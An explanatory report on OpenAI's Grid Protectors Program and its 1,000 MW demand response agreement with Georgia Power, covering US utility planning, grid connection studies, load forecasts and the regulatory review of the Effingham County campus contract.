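# OpenAI's call for utilities to count data center flexibility in grid planning and connection

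## How US utilities plan for and connect large customers

A compute campus is a very large data center site, often drawing hundreds or thousands of megawatts. Before a US utility can serve one, planners have to establish that the region has enough power plants and that the local wires can carry the power, and someone has to pay for whatever is missing. The work can take years. OpenAI launched its Grid Protectors Program on 2 November 2026. Under the program, the company offers to cut electricity use at its future US campuses when the grid is under strain, and asks utilities and regulators to count that ability in this planning.

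### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the peak

Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity used by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A campus that runs at 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), day and night uses about 8.8 million MWh a year. If it shut down for 20 hours, its annual use would fall by only 0.2%, but the grid would have one gigawatt less to supply in each of those hours.

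The timing of electricity use matters a great deal because utilities build for peak demand, the largest total draw on a system over a period. It typically occurs on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), points out that some of the peaks utilities build for come less than once a year on average. The rest of the time, much of the equipment has spare capacity.

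Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, is the usual measure of how fully a power system is used. A presentation of *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a study by Duke's Nicholas Institute, gives an average of 53% for US power systems between 2016 and 2024, with individual systems ranging from 43% to 61%. Average demand is an even smaller share of generating capacity, because utilities keep more capacity than the peak requires. *The Untapped Grid*, a study by the consultancy Brattle for GridLab and the Utilize Coalition, divides the energy a system delivers by its available capacity and takes 43% as representative of generation at a mid-sized utility.

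Some of that slack is necessary. Brattle notes that distribution equipment needs periods of low load to cool, and that operators need some excess capacity to take equipment out for maintenance or to get through extreme weather. But much of the slack exists only to meet demand in a few peak hours, and customers pay for it all year. A new customer who uses power only when there is slack adds little to that cost and helps pay it, while one who adds to the peak may force the utility to build more capacity.

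A memo hosted by the data center developer CloudHQ describes data centers as usually having high load factors, with the cutoff for "high" often set between 70% and 95%. Such steady use spreads the cost of existing plants and lines over more megawatt-hours. It also means a campus will probably be running near its maximum when other customers' demand peaks, although load factor alone does not establish this, according to the memo.

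### Enough power plants, enough wires

Resource adequacy means that a region as a whole has enough generation and dependable demand reduction to meet demand at a set standard of reliability. Planners forecast peak demand, add a margin for breakdowns and extreme weather, and compare the total with the capacity they expect to have. The usual US standard allows a shortfall on about one day in ten years.

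In a study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics modelled how far PJM could fall short of that standard. PJM runs the transmission system and wholesale electricity market in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. In the worst case, as DiGangi reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (2026), PJM would expect shortfalls on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times worse than its planning criterion. This is the most extreme of a range of scenarios, not a forecast, but it explains why planners hesitate to promise new data center campuses power from plants that have not been built.

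The connection study examines the grid at a particular location. Suppose the lines into a district can carry 1,000 MW with their largest circuit out of service, and the district's present peak is 800 MW. A 300 MW campus would raise the peak to 1,100 MW, 100 MW more than the lines can carry. In an average hour, the district might draw only 425 MW, leaving 575 MW of capacity, nearly twice what the campus needs. The utility would still have to strengthen the lines to serve everyone in the peak hour.

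A region with surplus generation may have a full line where a campus wants to connect, and a campus beside a strong substation may be in a region that is short of generation. Generation and line shortages can also occur at different hours, so a reduction that helps the region through a heat wave may do nothing for a line that overloads in October because another line is down for repair. Planners use the load forecast to assess both generation and transmission. PJM (2026) lists its January forecast's implications for its capacity auction, in which it pays plants to be available in a future year, and for its regional transmission study, so an error in the forecast affects both.

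### From request to energization

The process begins when a developer asks the local utility for service at a site, stating the maximum demand it wants and when it wants service to start. Utilities have always had big customers, such as smelters, but the requests have grown. The typical demand of the largest data centers ranges from 100 MW to more than 1,500 MW, according to *Enabling Large Load Deployment through Grid Upgrades and Greenfield Solutions* (Green, Morgan and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, has suggested treating a new customer of 50 MW or more at one site as a "large load."

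*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (FERC, 2026) describes how large customers connect to the grid in PJM. The customer requests a physical connection from the company that owns the local transmission lines, and each owner has its own procedures. PJM then does further studies. Generators, by contrast, apply directly to PJM, which studies them in batches. When announcing its yearly review of large loads in September, PJM (2026) stated that it has no load interconnection queue and relies on utilities to report upcoming loads. Because a developer can request power in several places and build in only one, PJM now requires utilities to ask their large customers whether they have duplicate requests elsewhere.

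In the study, engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid under stressed conditions. They remove a major line, transformer or plant from the model, check whether anything else overloads or voltage goes out of range, then put it back and remove the next. If they find a problem, they look for a network upgrade that would fix it, such as a heavier conductor, another transformer or sometimes a new line. The developer gets a list of the work needed, with an estimated cost and date.

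If the developer accepts, the parties sign contracts and the utility orders equipment, which often accounts for much of the wait. Norris and colleagues cite waits of two to five years for transformers in mid-2024, up from less than one year in 2020, and 151 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers in late 2023. Meanwhile, the developer needs land-use, construction and environmental permits. The utility may switch on the supply, a step called energization, in stages, allowing the campus to draw more power as each piece of the work finishes. Green and colleagues cite an estimate that staging can bring the first power in 12 to 18 months instead of five to eight years, though that must depend heavily on how much spare capacity the local grid already has.

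Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon currently take an average of 5.3 years to bring a data center from early development to the end of construction, while other developers take 8.4 years, according to the research firm BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). Most of the difference arises before construction begins.

### Firm and non-firm service

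Planners normally assume that a new campus will draw its full requested power at the hour when the grid is most strained, because the campus has asked for firm service, which entitles it to that much power even then. Firm service is grid service that the utility plans to have available at all times, including at peak demand and after the loss of a major line or plant. Operators can still cut off firm customers in an emergency, but the utility must build enough that they should rarely have to. Norris and colleagues observe that a load studied in this way is far more likely to trigger significant upgrades.

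In *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Arushi Sharma Frank argues that the practice is out of date for data centers. She writes that many grids model them like inflexible steel mills, although campuses often have their own generators or batteries. In Texas, she found studies that counted the batteries as additional demand, assuming they would charge while the computers were drawing maximum power.

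A rule that assumes batteries charge at the system peak overstates the need for wires, because charging then would make no sense. Planners have better reason to be cautious about relying on customers to reduce their demand. A backup generator may fail to start, and a company with work to finish may prefer to keep its computers running. If the planner has counted on a reduction that does not come, shared equipment is overloaded and the neighbors may lose power. A planner can safely study a data center campus at less than full draw only if something such as a contract or an automatic switch makes the lower figure dependable.

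Under non-firm service, the utility or grid operator may cut a customer's power under stated conditions. Utilities have long offered factories a form of this, called interruptible service. Generators can make a similar arrangement, giving up payment for capacity and accepting more frequent cuts in return for a quicker and cheaper connection. A customer can stay on non-firm service permanently or move to firm service once the network upgrades are complete. Curtailment is an official term for any reduction in a customer's draw from the grid, whether the operator orders it or the customer has agreed to it beforehand.

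### Who decides

Authority over this process is divided, in ways that vary by state. State utility commissions set retail rates for homes and businesses and oversee the plans of the utilities that serve them. FERC regulates interstate transmission and the wholesale markets. In much of the country, a grid operator such as PJM runs the transmission network and wholesale market for many utilities under a tariff, a document filed with FERC that sets the operator's rates and terms.

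Pennsylvania is an example of the divided arrangement. State law required its utilities to separate generation from the rest of their business, and they now deliver power but are not responsible for producing it. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission still has a duty to see that service is reliable, but the state relies on PJM's markets, which FERC regulates, for the supply of power.

Georgia kept the older, vertically integrated model, in which Georgia Power owns power plants and transmission lines and sells directly to the public. Its parent, Southern Company, does not belong to a grid operator. The Georgia Public Service Commission reviews the utility's plans for new plants and its retail rates, so one company and one state regulator make most of the decisions that affect a new data center campus. Texas differs because ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, is largely exempt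 from federal oversight, according to CSIS.

A company offering to reduce its demand may have to negotiate with one organization or several, depending on where it connects. In Georgia, it can negotiate with a single utility that both builds the power plants and studies the grid. In PJM, the local utility might accept the offer in its connection study while PJM still buys generation for the campus's full demand, or the reverse might happen. FERC found in June 2026 that PJM's tariff contained no study provisions specific to large loads, and ordered PJM to justify that or propose changes.

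### How much demand is coming

Electricity demand has grown little in two decades, but planners now expect it to grow quickly. As of 2025, PJM's record summer peak was still the 165 GW it reached in 2006. In 2021, PJM forecast that its summer peak would grow by 0.3% a year, according to *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026). In January 2026, it forecast growth of 3.6% a year for the next ten years.

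PJM's most widely cited forecast is that peak demand will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the growth. FERC repeated that figure in June 2026, but it dates from August 2025, and PJM lowered its expected 2030 peak by 875 MW in its January forecast. PJM expects a summer peak of 222 GW in 2036, about 66 GW more than in 2026. It expects average demand to rise by about 66 GW as well, so the growth is in effect constant day and night, and it would raise PJM's load factor from about 62% to 74%.

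BloombergNEF forecast in July 2026 that the US would have 118 GW of data center capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure was 52% higher than its forecast of seven months earlier. S&P Global (2026) puts grid demand from data centers, including cryptocurrency mining, at 64 GW in 2025 and about 183 GW in 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) projects that data centers will use the equivalent of 10% of US generation in 2030, or 14% if growth is faster. BloombergNEF's estimate is around 12% of electricity consumption, as Tom's Hardware reported in *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026).

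The best reason to be somewhat suspicious of these forecasts is that they can shrink when utilities ask developers to sign agreements. Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, cut the data center load it rated "high probability" by 40%, to 11 GW, after it began using transmission service agreements to screen out speculative projects (Howland, *Exelon 'high probability' data center load falls 40%*, 2026). Other forecasts in the region also fell. PJM had been planning a special purchase of 6,800 MW of capacity to cover an expected shortfall, but by November analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

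The national forecast was rising in the same months that PJM's utilities were lowering theirs. The two conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different evidence. BloombergNEF attributes its increase mainly to another 101 GW of announced projects, and it found that companies that had never built a data center were behind 52 of the 100 largest. PJM gives near-term weight to projects with firm commitments, such as a signed agreement to pay for a substation, which is better evidence than an announcement that a campus will be built. The speed of grid connections is also a constraint. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. At that pace, meeting its 2035 forecast would require 48 GW of gas generation at the data centers themselves.

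The dispute has reached the capacity auction that PJM planned for December 2026. State ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor urged a delay until PJM took data centers out of the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise face billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). PJM's next long-term forecast is due in January 2027.

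## What OpenAI is asking for and offering

OpenAI's announcement of 2 November 2026, *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, opens by citing BloombergNEF's forecast for the claim that US data center capacity will exceed 100 GW by 2030. OpenAI presents this growth as a chance to strengthen the grid if the new campuses can adjust their power use. It promises to work with utilities, regulators and policymakers on arrangements for its future campuses to reduce demand when the grid is under strain.

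For most campuses, OpenAI has so far promised only to negotiate. It commits to cutting power use by a set number of megawatts once it signs a contract with a utility. At launch, it had one such agreement, with Georgia Power, for up to 1,000 MW at a planned campus in Effingham County.

### Which campuses, and who pays

According to Geman's *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (2026), the program covers US campuses that OpenAI directly develops. That probably leaves out much of the computing the company will use over the next few years. OpenAI's main building effort is Stargate, which aims for 10 GW of US capacity by 2029. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) shows how much of that effort relies on other companies. Oracle and Vantage are the partners in Wisconsin, and Oracle and Related Digital are the partners in Michigan. Microsoft builds further campuses for OpenAI. The first Stargate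 site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running in January 2026, so it is not a future campus. A site in Milam County, Texas, is harder to classify because OpenAI is developing it with SB Energy.

By January 2026, OpenAI had already planned well over half of the 10 GW. The new program may therefore matter more for the company's later data centers than for Stargate's current sites, unless OpenAI's partners make similar offers.

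OpenAI has committed to pay the full infrastructure and electric-service costs of serving the campus in Georgia. Elsewhere, it has so far stated only a principle. *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, quotes the company as saying that families and small businesses should not have to subsidize a campus's electricity. OpenAI adds that large computing facilities should pay their own costs and help utilities manage the systems they depend on.

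It also points to long-term contracts and financial assurances, which can protect other customers if a project is late, shrinks or never opens. Flexibility doesn't reduce that risk, because a utility that builds a substation for a campus still has to recover the cost from someone if the developer abandons the project. A long-term contract can require the developer to keep paying, and a deposit or bank guarantee gives the utility money to draw on if the developer can't.

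OpenAI acknowledges that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission. A data center that cuts its power use for a few hours a year still consumes almost as much electricity over the year, so it needs power plants to generate it and transmission lines to carry it.

### What OpenAI and the utilities still have to agree

OpenAI wants to agree with the utility on how much demand each campus can shed, how quickly and for how long. Geman reports that the terms will vary by site and that the company will announce them as it settles them.

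The number of megawatts a data center can cut is of little use to a utility without knowing how long the cut can last and how much notice it requires. A hypothetical 1,000 MW campus might be able to drop 400 MW for four hours, given an hour's notice. A utility that expects to run short between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. on a hot day could use all of it. If a line fails and operators need relief within ten minutes, the campus could not respond in time. In a three-day freeze, with a peak each morning and another each evening, it would help once, and any further help would depend on how soon the campus could cut its load again.

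The freeze is a fair test because OpenAI says it has a northern cold snap and a southern heat wave in mind. A contract would also have to state how many times a year the utility may call on the campus, who decides when the grid is under strain, and what the campus owes if it fails to respond.

### What it asks of utilities and regulators

OpenAI is much less definite about what it wants in return. According to Newsroom America, the company ends its announcement by calling Georgia a starting point and saying it will work with utilities, regulators and policymakers on practical arrangements for future campuses. Neither Newsroom America nor Geman mentions a request for a particular rule, for quicker treatment in connection studies, or for utilities to plan on less than a campus's full demand.

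The closest OpenAI comes to a request is its stated goal that its campuses' ability to cut demand should be "a resource that utilities can call on" when the grid is strained. But a utility could accept that help in a heat wave and still build enough plants and lines to meet the campus's full demand. The reduction would then be useful in an emergency but save no construction. The utility builds less, or connects the campus earlier, only if its planners assume the reduction beforehand.

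Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* reports that the program would let data centers go online sooner instead of waiting for additional power sources. This is the outlet's description, not a quotation from OpenAI, but it is consistent with what the company had told federal regulators eleven months earlier.

### The December 2025 filing

In October 2025, FERC invited comments on a Department of Energy proposal about connecting large loads to the interstate transmission system. OpenAI (2025) replied on 5 December with a four-page filing signed by Keith Heyde, a director of industrial compute. OpenAI urged FERC to preserve reliability while improving the "speed, predictability, and scalability" of large connections. It asked for a framework that would accommodate flexibility, integrate power plants and storage located with the load, and enforce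 consistent timelines. It also encouraged steps to expedite "ready, high-value large loads," including those that help the US stay ahead in AI research, a group that OpenAI presumably thinks includes its own campuses.

In the filing, OpenAI named its flexibility work the Grid Flexibility Initiative. It argued that AI data centers could support the grid in extreme heat or cold if they came with generation, flexible load and demand response, and that the grid would need less new infrastructure if they could use less power at peak times. It blamed "outdated peak-demand planning" for holding back capacity that flexibility could release. This criticism is the closest OpenAI comes in these documents to asking planners to count flexible demand. But it gave planners no megawatt figures to count, named no campus and set no terms for curtailment, and it said only that it would deploy the initiative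 "where possible."

OpenAI relied on outside research for this point, citing a report from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy and an MIT working paper on whether flexible data centers mean lower costs and higher emissions. The filing discusses the lower costs but not the emissions. Much of the rest is about industrial competition with China, which OpenAI said had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of the US grid.

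OpenAI asked for a framework that "aligns cost responsibility with national infrastructure benefits." The phrase is ambiguous, but it could mean that a project that benefits the whole country should not pay all of its own grid costs. If so, the company's position changed considerably over the next two months.

### The January 2026 community plan

In *Stargate Community*, OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" so that its operations would not raise local electricity prices. Each Stargate site would get its own plan. Depending on the region, the project might fully fund dedicated power and storage, or add and pay for new generation and transmission.

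The plan listed flexibility as one of several ways to keep the commitment. OpenAI would work with utilities and grid operators on strategies for running campuses as flexible loads, which could take part in demand response programs and cut consumption when peak conditions or grid stress were forecast. The plan did not specify whether OpenAI would also offer to respond to sudden events such as a power plant failure, which is harder than reducing demand for a forecast heat wave.

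None of the three projects it gave as examples involved a campus drawing less power on request:

- In Wisconsin, the partners are working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new capacity, including solar and batteries, and underwriting all of the power infrastructure through a dedicated electricity rate.
- In Michigan, DTE Energy will supply the campus from existing resources and from a new battery that the project pays for.
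- In Milam County, SB Energy plans to fund and build generation and storage to cover most of the campus's needs.

These arrangements mostly add supply, though they may well protect the neighbors, and batteries can lower a site's draw from the grid for a few hours.

The two documents also differ on who will invest some of the money. In its December filing to FERC, OpenAI wrote that "we" would invest at least $175 million in regional infrastructure around an unnamed hub. Under the January plan, OpenAI's partners will spend the same minimum in Wisconsin, some of it on restoring water. The matching figure suggests that the hub is the Wisconsin site. If so, the filing overstated OpenAI's own contribution.

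The plan did not settle local objections. Keerthi Ramesh's report on it in American Bazaar cited critics' concerns that sudden demand from data centers strains regional grids and contributes to higher rates for nearby residents.

### What became more specific

By November 2026, OpenAI could name a campus, a utility that had signed an agreement and a maximum reduction in megawatts, none of which it had specified in December 2025. Its language on costs had also become firmer. It had earlier referred to aligning responsibility for costs with national benefits, and it now referred to paying the full cost of service at Effingham County.

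OpenAI's offer has progressed less outside Georgia. The company has moved from developing "strategies" to agreeing on amounts, speed and duration, the terms a contract must contain, but it has published no minimum that every future campus will meet. Even the Georgia figure, "up to" 1,000 MW, is a maximum. The scope has also narrowed in one way, because the January commitments covered every Stargate site, including those that partners build, while Grid Protectors applies to campuses OpenAI develops itself.

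Geman writes that OpenAI is presenting the program as a step from aspirational pledges to a practical framework. That description seems fair for Effingham County, but a planner in another state would still have nothing to enter in a model.

### Other companies' commitments

OpenAI is one of several companies making such offers. The trade outlet Latitude Media reported that Google expanded its demand response to target machine-learning workloads, the same kind of work that would fill an OpenAI campus. The article is listed with the Catalyst podcast episode *The mechanics of data center flexibility*.

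Google, Microsoft and Meta also belong to DCFlex, a three-year initiative on flexible data centers run by the research institute EPRI. It grew from 14 members to 45 in about a year, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*. Joining a research program commits a company to much less than a utility contract does, so membership is better evidence of interest in flexibility than of how much power use companies will cut.

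In Manassas, Virginia, Nvidia, the software company Emerald AI and the developer Digital Realty are involved in a data center that S&P Global (2025) described as a proposed template for flexible AI infrastructure. Emerald AI's software suggests how a data center might act as a "resource that utilities can call on." A utility sends a request through a secure interface, and the software translates it into a reduction in power use the data center can carry out. Mansi Shah, the company's head of product, told Construction Dive that utilities keep "full dispatch authority" and that Emerald AI does not directly control either side's operations.

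The industry lacks a common form of commitment. Trabish (2026) found in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that data center companies want to get online and utilities want to connect them, but both are still looking for shared operating guidelines. In *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries*, EPRI says utilities can make only limited use of flexible loads because there are no common definitions, evaluation tools or performance expectations. It wants to replace "fragmented, bespoke approaches" with ones that others can copy.

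For now, OpenAI plans to negotiate separately for each campus. This makes sense because a campus served by a weak line needs to offer different things from one in a region short of generation. But each utility has to work out for itself how far to trust the offer, and outsiders will struggle to compare a gigawatt of flexibility from one company with a gigawatt from another.

### Reactions

OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Geman that the program reflected better technology, feedback from communities and a change of thinking in the industry. He said that in a meeting he attended a year earlier, another large data center company had defended "five nines," the idea that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time. He did not think anybody was doing that now. OpenAI also argues that data centers can benefit other customers because their steady demand spreads the cost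 of the grid over more electricity sales.

Tom's Hardware gave the most favorable outside assessment. It saw advantages for both sides, since other customers keep their power and the data centers open sooner.

Latitude Media was more doubtful. According to AtmoGreen Studio's *OpenAI veut des centres de données capables de lever le pied*, Latitude Media argued that the program's real effect will depend on the contracts OpenAI signs and on whether OpenAI honors them in a crisis. AtmoGreen Studio, a French publication, adds that the 1,000 MW is planned capacity, not a reduction that any grid has yet received, and that it remains to be seen whether anyone will measure, verify and publish the results. It also notes that data centers' effect on electricity prices had become a sensitive subject before the midterm elections, and that OpenAI launched the program the day before the vote.

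These doubts are about whether data centers will deliver the flexibility they promise, which is hard to settle before a campus opens. Few people seem to object to the idea of flexible data centers. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a policy report hosted by Vanderbilt University, recommends that data center companies make their sites more flexible so that they can reduce demand. A permitting bill in the Senate would go further and explicitly allow states to make limits on a data center's power use a condition of grid service, Geman reports. In a state that imposed such limits, OpenAI would have to provide some of the flexibility it now offers voluntarily, so it would have less to bargain with.

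## The agreement with Georgia Power

OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power is for Project Camellia, a campus OpenAI plans to build on 1,400 acres in an Effingham County industrial park, near Savannah. Georgia Power will supply the campus with 3.2 GW, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. At full size, the campus would be the state's largest electricity user, needing about as much power as three of Plant Vogtle's nuclear reactors produce, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Georgia Power's current statewide capacity is 22 GW, according to a Georgia Public Service Commission fact sheet.

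Reports differ on the project's cost. *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (Lannigan, 2026) gave $20 billion when OpenAI announced the project in July, and most later coverage repeats that figure. *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives more than $30 billion for four buildings totaling 4.4 million square feet, but does not explain the difference. The higher figure may count later phases or more of the equipment. The two figures work out to about $6 million and $9 million per megawatt. Both are probably too low to include the AI chips, which usually cost more than the buildings that house them.

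### The August review

Georgia has special rules for new customers of 100 MW or more. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations*, from April 2025, requires the utility to file each contract with such a customer at least 30 days before signing it. If the commission's staff does not object in that time, the contract counts as approved. If the staff does object, the contract still goes through unless the five elected commissioners act within another 30 days, so a contract of any size can take effect without a vote.

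Georgia Power filed a 100-page unsigned contract on 15 July 2026, a week before OpenAI announced the project, according to The Current GA (2026), a news site on the Georgia coast. The commission staff's review was due to end on 14 August. On 13 August, Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, told commissioners that his staff would object unless the company agreed to changes. An objection would have been the first under the new rules.

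The commission's two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, also pressed the utility. Both had won their seats in 2025, when voters were angry about rising electric bills. Hubbard, who had read the contract, told the meeting that its terms did not "provide sufficient financial guardrails to protect ratepayers" and urged the staff to object. Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County, said that a customer wanting this much energy should expect an equal amount of scrutiny. The Republican chairman, Jason Shaw, said he would not interfere with the staff.

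Georgia Power agreed that same day to treat 27 July as the filing date, which extended the deadline to 26 August. Patty Durand, founder of Georgians for Affordable Energy, complained to The Current GA (2026) that the new deadline fell one day before the commission's energy committee was to meet.

About an hour before the deadline, the staff and the utility filed a joint statement, and the staff did not object. This was the seventh contract to pass under the rules, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). Johnson said she felt assured that the agreement protected residents and small businesses. Hubbard welcomed the added guarantee but thought the contract had received too little scrutiny. He pointed out that it was far larger than what the commission typically approves in a 20-year resource plan. Outside parties can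 contest those plans after seeing much of the data under a nondisclosure agreement.

Georgia Power made three main concessions in the joint statement filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). It promised not to charge ordinary customers for certain losses if a data center leaves early, to report publicly on its data center customers twice a year, and to raise an earlier commitment on residential rates. The statement does not mention demand response, which Georgia Power had already announced in July. As far as the public record shows, the staff cleared the contract because of its financial terms, and the 1,000 MW did not affect the decision.

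### What is public and what is secret

Georgia Power filed the signed contract on 27 August. In *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, the utility's regulatory director, Haswell (2026), gave the contract's size as 3,210 MW and its approval date as 26 August, and classified the rest as a trade secret "in its entirety." Other public information about the contract comes from press releases, the joint statement and the commission's general rules for such contracts.

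| Term | What is public | What Georgia Power withheld at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,210 MW, in phases from 2028 to 2032 | The yearly schedule |
| Length | 25 years | Renewal terms |
| Costs | OpenAI pays the full infrastructure and service costs | The amounts, and how the utility calculates them |
| Minimum bill | OpenAI pays the regular rate or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher | The minimum |
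| Early exit | OpenAI owes the minimum bills for the rest of the term | The total, and any other exit terms |
| Collateral | The commission's rules provide for it | The amount and form |
| Demand response | Up to 1,000 MW, at Georgia Power's discretion | Notice, duration, number of calls, penalties and any discount |

The minimum bill is the main financial protection. The utility sets it to recover the generation and transmission costs of serving the new customer, so OpenAI would keep paying those costs even if the campus used much less power than planned. The commission can later raise the regular rate but not the minimum, so it could not correct a minimum that was set too low. When the commission adopted these rules, its staff had seen only a framework for the calculation, "not a definitive calculation that Staff can replicate," and reserved the right to object to the amount in any contract.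 The staff has since confirmed that OpenAI's contract complies with the rules, but outsiders cannot check this.

Georgia Power (2026) gave the 25-year figure in July when describing its right to reduce deliveries to the campus. The figure presumably applies to the whole contract.

That right to reduce deliveries is a strength of the agreement. According to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*, Georgia Power may use it at its own discretion when the grid is under stress, so OpenAI doesn't decide when reductions are needed. Hubbard, otherwise a critic of the deal, called the provision "a good thing" and wanted it in every data center contract. The agreement is the first of its kind for a Georgia Power customer.

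The contract must contain more than this. Georgia Power promised to file a public summary within ten days of the joint statement, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that it was unclear how detailed it would be. In November, when OpenAI was presenting the deal as the model for a national program, Geman still reported only the maximum reduction.

The phrase "up to 1,000 MW of flexible demand response" could describe very different arrangements. If Georgia Power could call on the full gigawatt for 200 hours a year at ten minutes' notice, it would have something close to an emergency power plant. If it were limited to three two-hour calls with a day's notice, it might get through a single heat wave.

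### Checking the gigawatt

A reduction of 1,000 MW is 31% of the campus's contracted demand, which matches the "about one-third" that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. If the campus were running at its full 3,210 MW, it would still draw 2,210 MW after the largest cut, about a tenth of what Georgia Power's present fleet can produce. Project Camellia would therefore still add more to the system's peak than either of the two newest Vogtle reactors could supply.

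The full gigawatt will not be available at first. Georgia Power will phase in delivery over about four years, and a campus drawing 600 MW in its first phase can't cut its use by 1,000 MW. Neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI must offer a third of the power it is using during those years, or nothing until the campus reaches a certain size.

Even at full size, how much relief the campus gives the grid depends largely on how the contract measures a cut. Suppose the campus is drawing 2,700 MW when Georgia Power calls for one. If the contract requires OpenAI to drop 1,000 MW from its current use, the campus goes down to 1,700 MW. If it only requires the campus to stay below 2,210 MW, the grid gets 490 MW of relief. A planner may still want a ceiling, because it fixes the most that the utility has to supply when the grid is strained.

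OpenAI equates the 1,000 MW with the average electricity demand of roughly 700,000 households, which it says is more than Washington, D.C., and Boston combined, Newsroom America reported. The arithmetic is sound, because 1,000 MW spread across 700,000 homes is 1.43 kilowatts each, or about 1,040 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, close to the 1,000 kWh that Georgia Power treats as typical for a residential customer.

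But this is an average over the whole year, and homes draw much more when heating or air conditioning is straining the grid. If each home drew 4 kilowatts, the same 1,000 MW would cover 250,000 of them. The comparison gives a fair sense of how large a gigawatt is, but it greatly overstates how many homes the cut could keep running when the grid is strained.

### The savings projections

Reports of the deal usually mention Georgia Power's projections that customers will save about $950 million a year from 2029, and that a residential customer who uses 1,000 kWh will save at least $15 a month. OpenAI's November announcement gave these figures alongside the gigawatt of demand response, which makes them easy to mistake for the value of flexibility.

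WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, describes the $950 million as extra revenue from all of Georgia Power's new large customers, totaling $2.847 billion from 2029 through 2031. The utility's own announcement, printed in tED Magazine's *Georgia Power's 3.2-GW OpenAI Power Deal Approved*, ties the household figure to projects announced so far and to "projected future growth in the state," so some of the customers have yet to sign. The money comes from selling more electricity, and cutting the campus's supply for a few hours would, if anything, slightly reduce sales.

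The dates also support this. In December 2025, Georgia Power committed to $8.50 a month, or $102 a year. Its 22 July release, which announced the 1,000 MW of demand response, still gave the figure as $102. The utility raised it to $15 a month, or $180 a year, five weeks later, in the statement that settled the staff's objections. To support the higher figure, the utility agreed to assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers when it proposes its next rates.

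The two figures are at least compatible. Georgia Power has 2.8 million customers, and if each saved $180 a year, the total would be about $500 million. The other $450 million or so would have to go to businesses and to households that use more electricity than is typical.

The $15 reduction covers only 2029, 2030 and 2031, and it depends on the approval of enough large contracts to use the generating capacity the commission authorized in December 2025. The promise is for "downward pressure," meaning that base rates will be $15 a month lower than they would otherwise have been. The Current GA (2026) pointed out that storm damage and fuel costs could exceed the reduction, so a family's bill might still rise.

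Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, said the benefits rested on "theoretical assumptions." That seems right about the total, which depends on data centers that may never open. The $15 is more certain because Georgia Power has agreed to build a minimum revenue figure into its rates. If it collects less in those three years, it should have to absorb the difference.

### Whether flexibility changed the plan

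Georgia Power claims a separate benefit from the 1,000 MW. In its July release, it wrote that the demand response would allow it to "invest in fewer new generation resources to serve future growth" and save customers money in the long term. The company did not estimate the savings or name a plant it would cancel or postpone.

The commissioners had made the largest decision about new plants seven months earlier, in December 2025, when they voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power increase its capacity by about half. Amy (2025), of the Associated Press, reported a construction cost of $16.3 billion and a staff estimate that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the utility's profit. The commission's newsletter, *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026), lists the expansion as 9,885 MW, with about 80% for new large customers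 such as data centers.

The staff had first recommended approving only about a third of the new supply and called the rest "speculative," according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). OpenAI's contract made the expansion look less speculative because it would take up about 40% of the capacity meant for large customers. In that sense, the campus has so far helped justify new power plants more than it has reduced the need for them.

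Other evidence suggests that OpenAI joined a plan already under way. The Effingham Herald found from a map of Georgia Power's grid projects that the utility had been preparing for a customer of this kind before OpenAI announced Project Camellia. Part of the expansion is at Plant McIntosh, a gas plant in the same county. Joshua Peacock, a Georgia Power spokesman, said in August that the utility had the capacity to serve the campus and the other large customers it expects. Oladimeji reports that Georgia Power will add 3.2 GW of generation under the deal. That figure does not subtract the flexible gigawatt, though he may be repeating the size of the contract.

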